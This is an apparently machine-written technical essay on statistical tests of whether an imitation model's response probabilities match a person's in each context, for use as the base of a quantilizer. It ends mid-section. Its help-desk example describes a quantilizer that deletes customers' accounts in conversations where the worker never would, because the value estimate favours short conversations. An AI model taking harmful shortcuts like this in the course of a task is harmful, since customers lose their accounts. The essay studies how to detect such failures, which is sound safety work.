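# Testing conditional fidelity when each human context is observed only once

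## One human response per context: what can and cannot be tested

An imitator is a model that learns from records of human behaviour to act as a person would. Its input is a context x, which is all the information the person had before acting. Its output is a probability distribution Q(y|x) over responses y, such as sentences, chess moves or button presses. P(y|x) is the corresponding distribution for the person, or for a population if many people supplied the records. Anyone with the model can compute Q, but P is unknown, and the only evidence about it is what people do.

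Conditional fidelity is the closeness of Q(y|x) to P(y|x) in each particular context, not just on average. Suppose a company trains an imitator on a help-desk worker's conversations, so that x is the conversation so far and y is the worker's next message or action. In one conversation out of 10,000, the customer asks to close their account and the worker deletes it. The worker deletes nothing in the other 9,999. An imitator that gave deletion a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every conversation would match the worker's overall rate exactly, but that probability would be far too low in the conversation where the customer asked and too high in all the others.

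Imitators also learn tasks that unfold step by step. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained imitators on Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in the valley between two hills. Carey played 901 rounds by hand, then fitted a small neural network to predict the player's action from the state of the game. The context is the car's position and velocity, and the response is a push left, a push right or no push.

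In both examples, almost every context occurs only once. Position and velocity are decimal numbers, and two rounds will hardly ever match on both to the last digit. Twenty words from a vocabulary of a thousand make 10⁶⁰ possible messages. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), contexts cannot repeat, because each context is the whole history of the task so far and each history is longer than the one before it. Its imitator compares candidate policies (rules that give a probability to every action after every history) by multiplying the probabilities that each policy gave to the human's past actions. Each factor comes from a different history and uses one human action.

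Testing fidelity differs from testing a die, which can be rolled six hundred times to estimate a single distribution. A dataset with one human response to each of a million conversations has only one draw from each of a million distributions.

### Why a quantilizer needs context-specific probabilities

Average closeness is enough for some purposes. For example, the company could use the faulty imitator to make a good forecast of how many accounts the worker will delete next year. The fault becomes a problem when another system selects among the imitator's responses.

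A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution ranked by estimated value, does this by design. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor was worried about agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimate leaves out something people care about, such an agent can choose a strange and harmful shortcut. A quantilizer stays closer to its base, and a natural base is human behaviour, with each action weighted by a person's probability of taking it. In practice the base would be an imitator. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the obvious way to build one, which is to train a generative model on human text, draw many samples and return the best. It adds that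 the model must never produce a bad output, even when sampled many times.

A quantilizer ranks the possible responses in a context from the highest estimated value down, keeps them until their probabilities under the base add up to q, discards the rest, and divides what remains by q so that it sums to one. A response on the kept list then has probability Q(y|x)/q, the response at the cut-off has at most that, and all others have zero. So a quantilizer can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most 1/q, a bound that Carey proves. The safety argument rests on this bound, which implies that for any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as relying on the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer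 at most 100 times as much.

That guarantee limits how much more likely the quantilizer is than the imitator to take an action, so it applies relative to the person only if the imitator is faithful. Suppose the person would take some action once in a million times in a given context. With a faithful imitator and q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. If the imitator wrongly gives the action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to 1 in 100, and the quantilizer reaches that limit whenever the action is well inside the top 1% by estimated value. Relative to the person, the multiplier is 1/q times Q(y|x)/P(y|x), the ratio of the imitator's probability to the person's.

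At the help desk, suppose the value estimate favours short conversations. Deleting the account ends a conversation quickly, so deletion ranks at the top. The quantilizer then deletes accounts in 1 conversation out of 100, including those of customers who wanted help with a password. The worker never deletes accounts in those conversations. The imitator had the overall deletion rate right, but this doesn't prevent the harm, because deletion is harmless only in the contexts where the worker does it.

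A theorem that Carey takes from Taylor shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, some hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations makes the strategy's guaranteed performance unboundedly bad. For an imitator, the ratio Q/P therefore matters much more than the difference Q − P. Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability onto an action the demonstrators never take is a tiny error by most measures of distance, but it makes the ratio infinite. The ratio can also grow with repetition. A quantilizer that filters each turn of a conversation separately can multiply the probability of a particular pair of replies by 1/q², which is 10,000 for q = 0.01. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

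Carey's experiments had a gap between base and imitator because the quantilizers learned from samples of human play, without access to the distribution behind them. Carey lists this lack of access among the things that could void the guarantee. Of the three games, only Video Pinball met the theory's conditions, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The gap may not be the reason, since the quantilizers were also only approximations and the experiments don't separate the two possible causes.

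### What a single response can reveal

A test of fidelity is a rule that takes contexts and responses and either raises an alarm or doesn't. A test has level α if, whenever the imitator is faithful, it raises an alarm with probability at most α. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the imitator is unfaithful, which depends on how the imitator is unfaithful. These are the usual statistical definitions, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) uses them too. A test that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has level 5% and power 5%, so a useful test at that level needs power above 5%.

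One human response in one context can be enough to detect that an imitator gives very little probability to an action a person commonly takes. Before seeing the response, the tester picks a class of replies that the imitator is unlikely to give in that context. Suppose the class is refusals of a refund, the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the worker refuses the refund. Either a 1-in-1,000 coincidence has happened or the imitator gave refusals too little probability. This test has level 0.001, and if the worker's true probability of refusing is 0.8, it has power 0.8.

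Even a perfect imitator assigns a minute probability to almost every particular thirty-word reply, because there are so many ways to phrase the same thing. The observed reply's low probability is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the imitator. Before seeing the reply, the tester needs to choose a class of replies whose total probability under the imitator is small.

One response provides almost no evidence of the opposite error. Suppose the imitator assigns deletion a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a context where the worker would never delete. The worker does not delete, an outcome with probability 0.9999 under the imitator's distribution and 1 under the worker's. The response therefore favours the worker's distribution by a factor of only about 1.0001.

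No other test avoids this problem. For a single response, the probability of an alarm is a weighted sum of the response probabilities, with every weight between 0 and 1. Replacing Q by P changes that sum by at most the total probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.0001. A test with level 5% therefore has power of at most 5.01%, compared with 5% for a test that ignores the data. A single response can expose a quantilizer that puts too little probability on a common action, but that error mostly makes the agent less useful. The error that breaks the cost bound is too much probability on a rare action, which a single response barely reveals.

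More contexts do help detect some errors. If the worker never deletes an account in any conversation, enough conversations without a deletion will show that the imitator's probability of 1 in 10,000 is too high, although the number required grows roughly as the reciprocal of that probability. The evidence adds up because the imitator overestimates the probability in every conversation. It does not add up at the original help desk, where a million conversations contain about a hundred deletions and the imitator predicts about a hundred. Each deletion would be a striking surprise if it were the only response collected, but the imitator's probabilities imply about a hundred such deletions in a million conversations.

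### Many contexts and a hidden rule

A thought experiment shows how bad this can get. Suppose the only possible responses are yes and no, and the imitator gives each a probability of one half in every context. The person follows a fixed rule that determines each answer from details of the context, perhaps a comma or the customer's surname. The tester does not know the rule, so we treat it as if someone had drawn it up beforehand by tossing a fair coin for every possible context and writing down the result.

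The tester now collects one response in each of n different contexts.

1. If the imitator is faithful, the n responses are n independent tosses of a fair coin, and every sequence of yeses and noes has probability 1/2ⁿ.
2. If the person follows the hidden rule, the responses are the entries for those n contexts in the list. The contexts all differ, so each entry comes from its own toss, and again every sequence has probability 1/2ⁿ.
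3. The data therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and any test raises an alarm with the same probability in both.
4. When the imitator is faithful, that probability is the false-alarm rate. When the person follows a hidden rule, it is the test's power, averaged over all the rules that the coin could have produced. The average power equals the false-alarm rate.

The result does not depend on the number of contexts, so a billion are no better than ten. Yet the imitator is badly wrong in every context, since it gives a probability of one half to an answer that the person would never give. The argument holds even if the tester knows Q perfectly, chooses the contexts, and has unlimited computing power.

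Suppose there are three contexts, each with one of two possible responses, and a test raises an alarm when all three responses agree. Fair coins agree in two of the eight possible sequences, so the false-alarm rate is 25%. Of the eight possible rules for answering the three contexts, the test always catches the two that give the same answer throughout and never catches the other six, so its average power is also 25%. Any other test with this false-alarm rate can catch some rules only by missing others. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have power of one half or more against at most a tenth of the rules, because otherwise its average power would exceed 5%.

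A test can still catch a particular rule that somebody has thought of. If the person says yes exactly when the message ends in a question mark, a tester who sorts the messages by their last character will find out within a few dozen responses. Similarly, anyone who separates the customers who asked for deletion from those who didn't will see the help-desk error at once. The argument concerns rules with no pattern that the tester could guess. How serious a problem this is depends on how often human behaviour contains such rules, which single responses can't establish either.

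The same four steps work for any imitator if the hidden list contains one draw from Q(y|x) for each context. If the imitator deletes with probability 1 in 10,000 in every context, the list describes a worker who always deletes in about one in 10,000 contexts, scattered among the rest, and never deletes in the others. One response per context cannot distinguish that worker from one who deletes with probability 1 in 10,000 everywhere. A quantilizer built on the imitator would be within its cost bound for one of these workers and far outside it for the other.

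### The same obstacle in statistics

Risk prediction has a similar problem, because nobody can rerun a patient's next five years, and once the medical record is detailed enough, no two patients share one. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that outcomes alone do not show whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere in between. In their example, half of the individuals have probability 1 and half have probability 0, but no efficient procedure can tell which are which, so predicting one half for everybody is the best computationally feasible model. This example relies on limits to computation, which the coin-flip argument does not need because its list has no pattern to compute.

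Estimating the probabilities is no easier than testing them. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considered procedures that take n contexts with one yes-or-no response each and return an interval for the probability of yes in a new context. The interval must contain the true probability, for example, at least 90% of the time, whatever the true distribution. If no context ever repeats, Barber's lower bound implies that the interval's average length is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1 for every n, even when the true probability is one half in every context. A procedure can match that length without any data by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise.

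Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that how much we can learn about individual contexts depends on whether those contexts repeat. With 100 possible contexts and a million responses, their formula gives 95% intervals with an average width below 0.04. With a single response in a context, the same formula gives a margin of plus or minus 1.36, which is wider than the whole scale. For contexts that never repeat, they plot the same data points twice, once with a smooth curve through the middle and noise scattered around it, and once with a jagged curve that passes close to every point and leaves hardly any noise. No finite sample can rule out the jagged curve.

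The proof is close to the coin-flip argument and works for any distribution of responses. It replaces the original distribution with a very long list of M contexts, each with one fixed response, and draws the data from that list. Unless the sample includes the same entry twice, it looks exactly like a sample from the original noisy distribution. With a thousand data points and a list of a trillion entries, the chance of drawing any entry twice is about one in two million. A method that has to be valid for every distribution must also be valid for the list, so it can never rule out that each context determines its response.

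Shah and Peters (2018) proved the general theorem in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) later worked out how much of it still holds when a test has to control its false alarms only in the limit of large samples.

Dwork and colleagues define a predictor as good relative to a family of checks if, on average over contexts, no check in the family gives noticeably different results on the predictor's simulated outcomes and on the real ones. If a check in the family can measure a harm, the imitator's average harm must therefore be close to the person's. This gives some support to the claim that undetectable errors are harmless. But a quantilizer can multiply the remaining gap, for example from 0.001 to 0.1 when q = 0.01. Taylor's proposal was also motivated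 by harms that the designers failed to write down, so there is little reason to expect the checks to measure them.

### The imitator can answer again

The tester has only one human response to each context but can sample the imitator's response to that context repeatedly, limited only by computing time. If the imitator is a language model, the tester can often calculate the probability of a given reply directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. For a whole class of replies, such as all the ways of deleting an account, the tester can estimate the probability by sampling. If 100 of a million samples delete the account, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000, give or take a fifth.

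So the tester can know Q as precisely as they like, and all the uncertainty is about P. This makes false alarms easy to control. The tester takes the contexts in the data, replaces each human response with a fresh draw from the imitator, runs the test, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in an alarm is the false-alarm rate, and calculating it requires no assumption about how people behave. This procedure cannot give the test power, because the coin-flip argument holds even when Q is known completely.

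Dwork and colleagues rank auditors by how much access they have to a predictor. Those with the least access see only individuals and outcomes. Others also see the predictions for those individuals, can query the predictor about people outside the sample, or can read its code. They argue from their results on computational complexity that auditors of risk scores should be able to make such queries, not just see past predictions. A developer testing its own imitator has all of this access, but nobody has comparable access to the person being imitated. Asking the same worker the same question again changes the context, since the worker may remember the first time, and asking a different worker means sampling from a different distribution.

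Researchers have four main ways to learn more, and many use more than one. Pooling combines the single responses from many contexts into one test or score, so that small errors in a common direction can add up. Calibration groups the contexts and compares the imitator's predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies in each group. Borrowing from similar contexts assumes that people respond alike in similar situations. According to *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), a test needs extra assumptions, such as this kind of smoothness, to have meaningful power. Repeated elicitation collects two or more human responses to the same context, which can help distinguish a person who follows a fixed rule, and so always gives the same answer, from one who answers at random.

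## The case for pooling: comparing human and imitated pairs in one test

A million conversations with one human reply each are also a million draws from a single distribution of (context, response) pairs, and pooling treats them that way. The tester builds a second set of pairs in which the imitator supplies the responses, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

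Suppose a help-desk worker gives a refund exactly when the customer reports a fault, which happens in 20% of conversations. The imitator gives a refund with probability 0.2 in every conversation. The overall refund rates match, but the pairs do not:

| Pair | Human | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, refund | 20% | 4% |
| Fault reported, no refund | 0% | 16% |
| No fault reported, refund | 0% | 16% |
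| No fault reported, no refund | 80% | 64% |

### Why equal pairs imply equal responses

This holds for every unfaithful imitator. Let π(x) be the probability of context x, and suppose the person and the imitator both answer contexts drawn from π. Then the two distributions of pairs are equal exactly when P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for almost every x, meaning for all contexts outside a set of probability zero. Matteucci and Kalinke (2026), in *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, give a proof that takes a few lines:

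1. If the response probabilities agree in almost every context, both kinds of pair come from the same recipe, so their distributions are equal.
2. For the converse, suppose the distributions of pairs are equal and the possible contexts form a list. Then π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x) for every pair. Dividing by π(x) gives P(y|x) = Q(y|x) in every context that can occur.
3. If contexts are continuous, like the position of a car, each one has probability zero and the division fails. Instead, take a class of responses B and let A be the set of contexts where P(B|x) is greater than Q(B|x). A context in A followed by a response in B is equally likely from both sources, so the difference P(B|x) − Q(B|x) averages to zero over A. A difference that is positive throughout A can do that only if A has probability zero. The same goes for the contexts where Q(B|x) is greater. Repeating this for a list of classes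 that together determine the whole distribution completes the proof.

The proof requires the person and the imitator to answer contexts from the same population. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that a test on pairs may otherwise reject a perfect imitator just because the contexts differ. Tests such as those in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) correct for different contexts, but a developer can avoid the problem by running the imitator on the contexts the person answered.

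The result is compatible with the coin-flip argument because the result concerns the full distribution of pairs, which no finite sample reveals. Given enough data, some pooled tests will detect any fixed error, but no single sample size is large enough for all errors.

### Replacing half of the human responses

Matteucci and Kalinke describe a simple way to turn this result into a test:

1. Collect n independent pairs of a context and a human response, and split them into two halves.
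2. In the first half, discard each human response and draw one from the imitator in the same context.
3. Calculate a number that measures how much the two halves differ.
4. Shuffle all the pairs, deal them into two new halves, and calculate the number again. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
5. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 numbers, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. Raise an alarm if it is 0.05 or less.

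If the imitator is faithful, all n pairs are independent draws from the same distribution. The original split is then equivalent to a random one, so its measured difference is no more likely than any other split's to be among the largest 5%. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, whether the person is consistent or erratic, and whether or not similar contexts lead to similar responses. A badly chosen measure of difference reduces the test's power but causes no extra false alarms.

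Because of the split, the test discards half of the human responses. The tester can't keep them all and add an imitated copy of every pair, because each context would then appear once in each group. Shuffling would put some contexts in the same group twice, which never happens in the original arrangement.

*Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) avoids the split by shuffling within contexts. Each context has one real response and one drawn from the model. If the model is faithful, swapping the two responses in any context leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. A swap only reverses the sign of the terms in the test statistic that involve that context, so the threshold comes from flipping signs at random. This controls the false-alarm rate exactly at any sample size. The paper applies the test to ProteinMPNN, a model that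 proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein structure, and finds that it did not fit the data for various protein families.

### When one reply becomes part of the next context

These guarantees require independent pairs, but pairs from the same conversation are not independent. The context of the worker's second reply includes the first reply. If the tester replaces the first reply without changing the rest of the record, the second context still contains the worker's original reply.

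Suppose the worker opens with "Hello" half the time and "Hi" the other half, and the imitator does the same. In the human records, the opening always matches the greeting in the next context. After the replacement, it matches only half the time. A test that combines turns from one conversation can detect this mismatch and reject a perfect imitator.

The simulation from the previous section, which keeps the recorded contexts and redraws every response, has the same weakness. *Bootstrap-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Parametric Families of Conditional Distributions* (Kremling and Dikta, 2024) uses a scheme of this kind and assumes independent pairs. In a conversation, fixing all the contexts fixes every reply except the last, because later contexts contain the earlier replies. Redrawing those replies while keeping the contexts gives a distribution that no real set of conversations follows.

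Taking one turn from each conversation fixes this if the conversations are independent, but the tester has to choose the turn without using what happened afterwards. Suppose half of the worker's first replies end the conversation and the other half lead to exactly one more turn. If the tester picks a turn at random from each finished conversation, every first reply that ended a conversation enters the sample, but only half of the others do. Two thirds of the first replies in the sample then end the conversation, compared with half of a faithful imitator's, so with enough data the test would reject the faithful imitator. The tester can safely draw a turn number beforehand and skip the conversations that do not reach it. Whether a conversation reaches turn five is already part of the context at turn five, so this choice does not distort the replies.

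The repair greatly reduces the number of usable pairs. Carey's 901 rounds of Mountain Car would yield at most 901, however many pushes each round contained. The repair does not help in the setting of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where a single history continues without restarting. For such data, Corradi and Swanson (2001), in *Bootstrap Conditional Distribution Tests In the Presence of Dynamic Misspecification*, use a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of consecutive observations to preserve the links between them. Their guarantee is a large-sample approximation, whereas the guarantee from shuffling independent pairs is exact.

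### Measuring the difference with a classifier

We can compare the two halves by training a classifier to tell human pairs from imitated ones. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the examples by source, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If both sources have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance, and the number of correct labels among m held-out examples behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin.

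In the refund example, the best rule labels a pair as human if the refund decision fits the fault report and as imitated if it doesn't. This is right for all human pairs and for 32% of imitated ones, which makes 66% overall. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of a classifier with accuracy ½ + ε:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√m − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With ε = 0.16, a hundred held-out pairs give a power of about 95%. With an accuracy of 51%, reaching the same power takes about 27,000 pairs.

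The formula holds only if the classifier has already found the pattern. More flexible classifiers can find more patterns but need more training data, which leaves fewer pairs for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with 20 hidden units to distinguish machine-learning papers on different subjects. It separated all five pairs of subjects in every trial, with 138 to 394 held-out examples, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% when the subjects were the same. Papers on different subjects are much easier to tell apart than a worker and a good imitator.

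### Measuring the difference with a kernel

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses these scores to compare two samples. It adds the average similarity between two human pairs to the average similarity between two imitated pairs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a human pair and an imitated one. This squared MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same, and with a sufficiently rich kernel it is positive whenever they differ.

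For pairs, the usual kernel is a product k(x,x′)·ℓ(y,y′), where k compares contexts and ℓ compares responses. Both choices affect the power. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared several kernels for language-model output to check whether companies that sell access to a model had altered it. A kernel that counts only identical replies finds few matches, since long replies seldom repeat. One that counts the positions where two replies have the same token did much better. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against altered models. But Gao and colleagues set k to one for identical prompts and zero otherwise. If no context repeats, every term that compares different records is zero, and so is the estimated MMD. A test on human conversations needs a k that also gives some weight to similar contexts.

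That becomes difficult when a context consists of many numbers, such as when software turns a conversation into a list of several hundred features. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distances between contexts then tend to be about equal, so k takes nearly the same value for every two contexts. The MMD between the human and imitated pairs shrinks towards a constant times the MMD between the responses alone. In the refund example the responses alone are identical, so the test would lose its power.

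Jin and colleagues show this in a simulation with 800 records. The response depends on one or two features of the context. The second source reverses the direction of this dependence in some cases, without changing the overall distribution of responses. With a single feature and reversals in 40% of cases, the MMD test detects the difference 99.8% of the time. With 200 features, most of them irrelevant, it detects the difference at most 6.6% of the time, even with reversals in 80% of cases.

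Jin and colleagues' own test trains an auxiliary model of each source on half of the records. On the other half, it checks whether the differences between actual responses agree with the differences that the auxiliary models predict. The theory requires the auxiliary models to approach the true response distributions as the data grow, and Jin and colleagues do not prove that neural networks do so. With reversals in 80% of cases, the test's power is 100% at 200 features and 80.6% at 2,000. Pooling can therefore work with complicated contexts if some model learns which features matter. A classifier is another way to learn this.

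### Using the imitator's probabilities directly

Both methods represent the imitator by samples, but the tester can often calculate Q(y|x). A goodness-of-fit test compares the human responses with these probabilities, so it needs no imitated responses and can keep every human response.

Andrews (1997), in *A Conditional Kolmogorov Test*, introduced an early test of this kind for economic models. Suppose the context is the price of an order and the response is the size of the refund. For a price of $50 and a refund of $20, the tester counts the orders of up to $50 that received at most $20 back, and subtracts the number that the model's probabilities imply. In general, with F(t|x) for the model's probability of a response no greater than t, the gap is:

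ν(t,x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ [1{yᵢ ≤ t} − F(t|xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ ≤ x}

Each 1{…} equals one if the condition inside holds and zero otherwise. The test statistic is the largest absolute gap over the observed contexts and responses. Andrews proved that the test has power against every fixed departure from the model.

The condition xᵢ ≤ x requires one context to be no greater than another in every feature. With 16 independent features, a given ordered pair of contexts meets this condition with probability 1 in 65,536, so probably no pair among 100 records will meet it. As Kremling and Dikta explain, each gap then contains only its own record and is at most 1/√n, so the test never rejects. Their own test avoids this problem by comparing only the overall distribution of responses with the model's average prediction, so it could not detect the faulty refund imitator either.

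*Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels* (Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf, 2020) replaces the ordering of contexts with a kernel. Its kernel conditional Stein discrepancy uses a Stein operator, which turns any suitable function of the response into a score whose average under the model is zero. If the scores of the human responses do not average to zero, the model is wrong. The operator uses the slope of log Q(y|x) with respect to y, so it applies to continuous responses such as locations.

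In October 2026, Matteucci and Kalinke extended the method to curved spaces and to discrete responses. For a finite set of responses, they arrange the responses in a circle, so that each has a next and a previous one. In the simplest case, the operator turns a function f into the score

f(previous y) − [Q(next y|x) / Q(y|x)] · f(y).

When the only responses are refund and no refund, each comes both before and after the other. Let f be one for a refund and zero otherwise, and let the imitator's probability of a refund be 0.2. A refund scores 0 − 0.8/0.2 = −4, and no refund scores 1 − 0 = 1. If the worker gives a refund with probability p, the average score is 1 − 5p, which is zero only if p = 0.2.

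The test multiplies the scores of two records, weights the product by a kernel k that measures how similar their contexts are, and averages over all pairs of records. When the imitator is wrong in the same direction in similar contexts, these products tend to be positive. At the refund desk, if k is one when both conversations include a fault report or neither does, and zero otherwise, the average is 0.2² × 16 + 0.8² × 1 = 1.28. If k is one for every pair, the average is (0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1)² = 0. So this method also depends on a kernel that separates the relevant contexts, and the problem Jin and colleagues found with many features can affect it too.

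The full statistic uses a response kernel ℓ to cover many functions f at once. Write yᵢ⁻ for the response before yᵢ on the circle, and rᵢ for the ratio Q(next yᵢ|xᵢ)/Q(yᵢ|xᵢ). The estimate is:

D² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) · [ℓ(yᵢ⁻,yⱼ⁻) − rⱼ ℓ(yᵢ⁻,yⱼ) − rᵢ ℓ(yᵢ,yⱼ⁻) + rᵢrⱼ ℓ(yᵢ,yⱼ)]

Matteucci and Kalinke prove that, with suitable kernels, the true value of D is zero exactly when P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for almost every context. To set the threshold, they multiply the term for records i and j by random signs WᵢWⱼ, recalculate the sum, and repeat. Unlike the sign flips of Glaser and colleagues, this controls false alarms only approximately, in large samples. The imitator also has to stay fixed during the test. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (Huang and Niu, 2025) shows that random signs can produce too many false alarms if the model was fitted to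 the same data, so the test needs conversations that weren't used in training.

### Experiments with protein angles and rankings

Matteucci and Kalinke compared their statistic with the MMD test on two artificial problems. In both, the context is a single number x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In the first, the response is a pair of angles that describe the shape of a protein. These angles cluster around a few stable arrangements, called rotamers, and cluster more tightly as x moves away from zero. In the second, the response is one of the 720 possible rankings of six items. Rankings close to a reference order are more likely, increasingly so as x moves away from zero.

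Each problem has three versions. In the first, the model is correct, which checks the test's level. In the second, a global shift, the model makes the responses five times as concentrated as they should be. At x = 0.5, each pair of items in the wrong order should reduce the probability of a ranking by a factor of about 1.6, but the model reduces it by a factor of about 12. In the third, which Matteucci and Kalinke call a local shift, the model uses the correct distribution with probability 0.8 and the shifted one with probability 0.2.

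Both tests kept to the 5% level within sampling error and had similar power against the global shift. The Stein statistic had more power against the local shift in both problems, and for rankings the MMD test barely detected it. The running times were similar.

Jitkrittum and colleagues had also found the MMD test weaker than their Stein tests on two problems with continuous responses, and attributed this to the information lost by representing the model with samples. The split may explain part of the gap in the 2026 experiments, because the MMD test used only half of the observed responses and the Stein test used all of them. Matteucci and Kalinke did not include the version by Glaser and colleagues, which needs no split, so their results do not show how much each explanation contributes.

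A single number is also a very simple context, and 720 rankings are few compared with the possible replies in a conversation. Matteucci and Kalinke could arrange the rankings in a circle so that neighbours differ by one small swap. If the responses were sentences and the circle followed the order of a dictionary, changing a word to the next one would usually produce nonsense. The ratio r would then be close to zero for most human replies, and the statistic would depend heavily on the few replies with a large ratio. It is not yet known whether the advantage over the MMD carries over to dialogue.

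### What a rejection and a non-rejection establish

If the pairs were independent and the contexts came from the same population, a rejection is evidence that the imitator's probabilities differ from the person's in some contexts that actually occur. The rejection alone does not show whether the difference is large or harmful, because with enough data a test can reject an imitator for using slightly too many commas.

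A classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on the imitator's error. The error in each context is the total amount of probability that has to move to turn Q(y|x) into P(y|x). At the refund desk it is 0.8 when the customer reports a fault and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 0.32 across contexts. No classifier can have a true accuracy above one half plus half of this average, so a true accuracy of 66% implies an average error of at least 0.32. Accuracy doesn't give an upper bound on the error, because an accuracy of 50% may mean either that the imitator is faithful or that the classifier missed the pattern.

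Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest finding where an imitator fails by looking at the examples that the classifier labels most confidently. Jitkrittum and colleagues built a second Stein test that searches for the contexts where the mismatch is easiest to detect. They trained a model on five million New York taxi trips to predict the drop-off point from the pick-up point, then used 12,000 other trips to examine two pick-up points. Their measure was higher at the point where the recorded drop-offs did not follow the separate clusters that the model predicted. Such a search requires setting aside part of the data, and it can reduce the test's power when the error is spread evenly over the contexts.

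A non-rejection rules out only the errors that the test would probably have caught. The tester can identify these by planting an error in a copy of the imitator, using the copy's responses in place of the human ones, and counting how often the test rejects. If it rejects in 95% of trials, a non-rejection on the real data is good evidence against an error of that kind and size. Gao and colleagues used known alterations in this way to measure power, the rate at which a test detects a real difference. Their best test readily detected most of the alterations, but with ten replies per prompt it had much less power against a model that ran at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision.

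## The case for calibration: checking predicted probabilities group by group

When a pooled test rejects an imitator, the tester knows that some of its probabilities are wrong but not which ones. A calibration check is more specific. The tester collects the conversations in which the imitator assigned a 20% probability to a refund, for example, and counts how often the worker gave one.

A calibration check compares a probability with a frequency, so it always needs a group of contexts. People have long disputed whether a single case has its own probability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) contrasts "groupist" accounts of probability, which start from frequencies in groups, with "individualist" accounts, which start from a probability for each case. Groupist accounts face a problem because every case belongs to many groups. Suppose the worker refunds 60% of customers who report a fault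 and 10% of customers who have already had a refund this year. Some customers belong to both groups, and there is no more reason to use one frequency as their probability than the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) explains that Dawid saw no conclusive way to choose the group, which is known as the reference class problem. Narrowing the group until its members share every detail does not help, because a group defined by a whole conversation has only one member.

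Calibration research avoids the problem by judging the imitator's probabilities together, against a stated set of checks. In this example, the refund probabilities would have to average 60% over the first group and 10% over the second. These two checks do not determine the probability for a customer in both groups, but they rule out many imitators.

### Calibration for a class of actions

Exact replies seldom repeat, so the tester chooses a class of actions A, such as all replies that delete the account. For each recorded context x, the tester calculates Q(A|x), the imitator's total probability for the class, and notes whether the worker's reply belongs to it. The imitator is calibrated for A if, among contexts where it gives A the same probability, the share of the worker's replies that belong to A matches that probability. For example, if the imitator is calibrated for deletion, the worker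 deletes the account in about 2% of the contexts where the imitator gives deletion a probability of 2%.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the same condition as a comparison of two kinds of pairs. One kind contains the predicted probability and the real outcome, and the other contains the predicted probability and an outcome drawn with that probability. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two kinds have the same distribution. This is the pooled comparison of the previous section with each context reduced to its predicted probability. The reduction makes the check feasible, since a million conversations may include thousands with a predicted probability near 2%, but it discards everything else about the context.

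Calibration is enough for users who base their decisions on the forecast alone. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for being without one on a wet day, so the best rule is to carry it when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who uses only a calibrated forecast can apply this rule as if the forecast were the true chance of rain. Calibration alone is not enough for a quantilizer, because its value estimate can depend on any detail of the conversation.

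The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and frequency. With p(x) for the predicted probability and y equal to one if the action occurs and zero otherwise, it is

ECE = E | E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |.

A neural network rarely gives the same probability twice, so testers usually sort its predictions into bins, such as 1% to 3%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted event occurred.

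### Two kinds of coin

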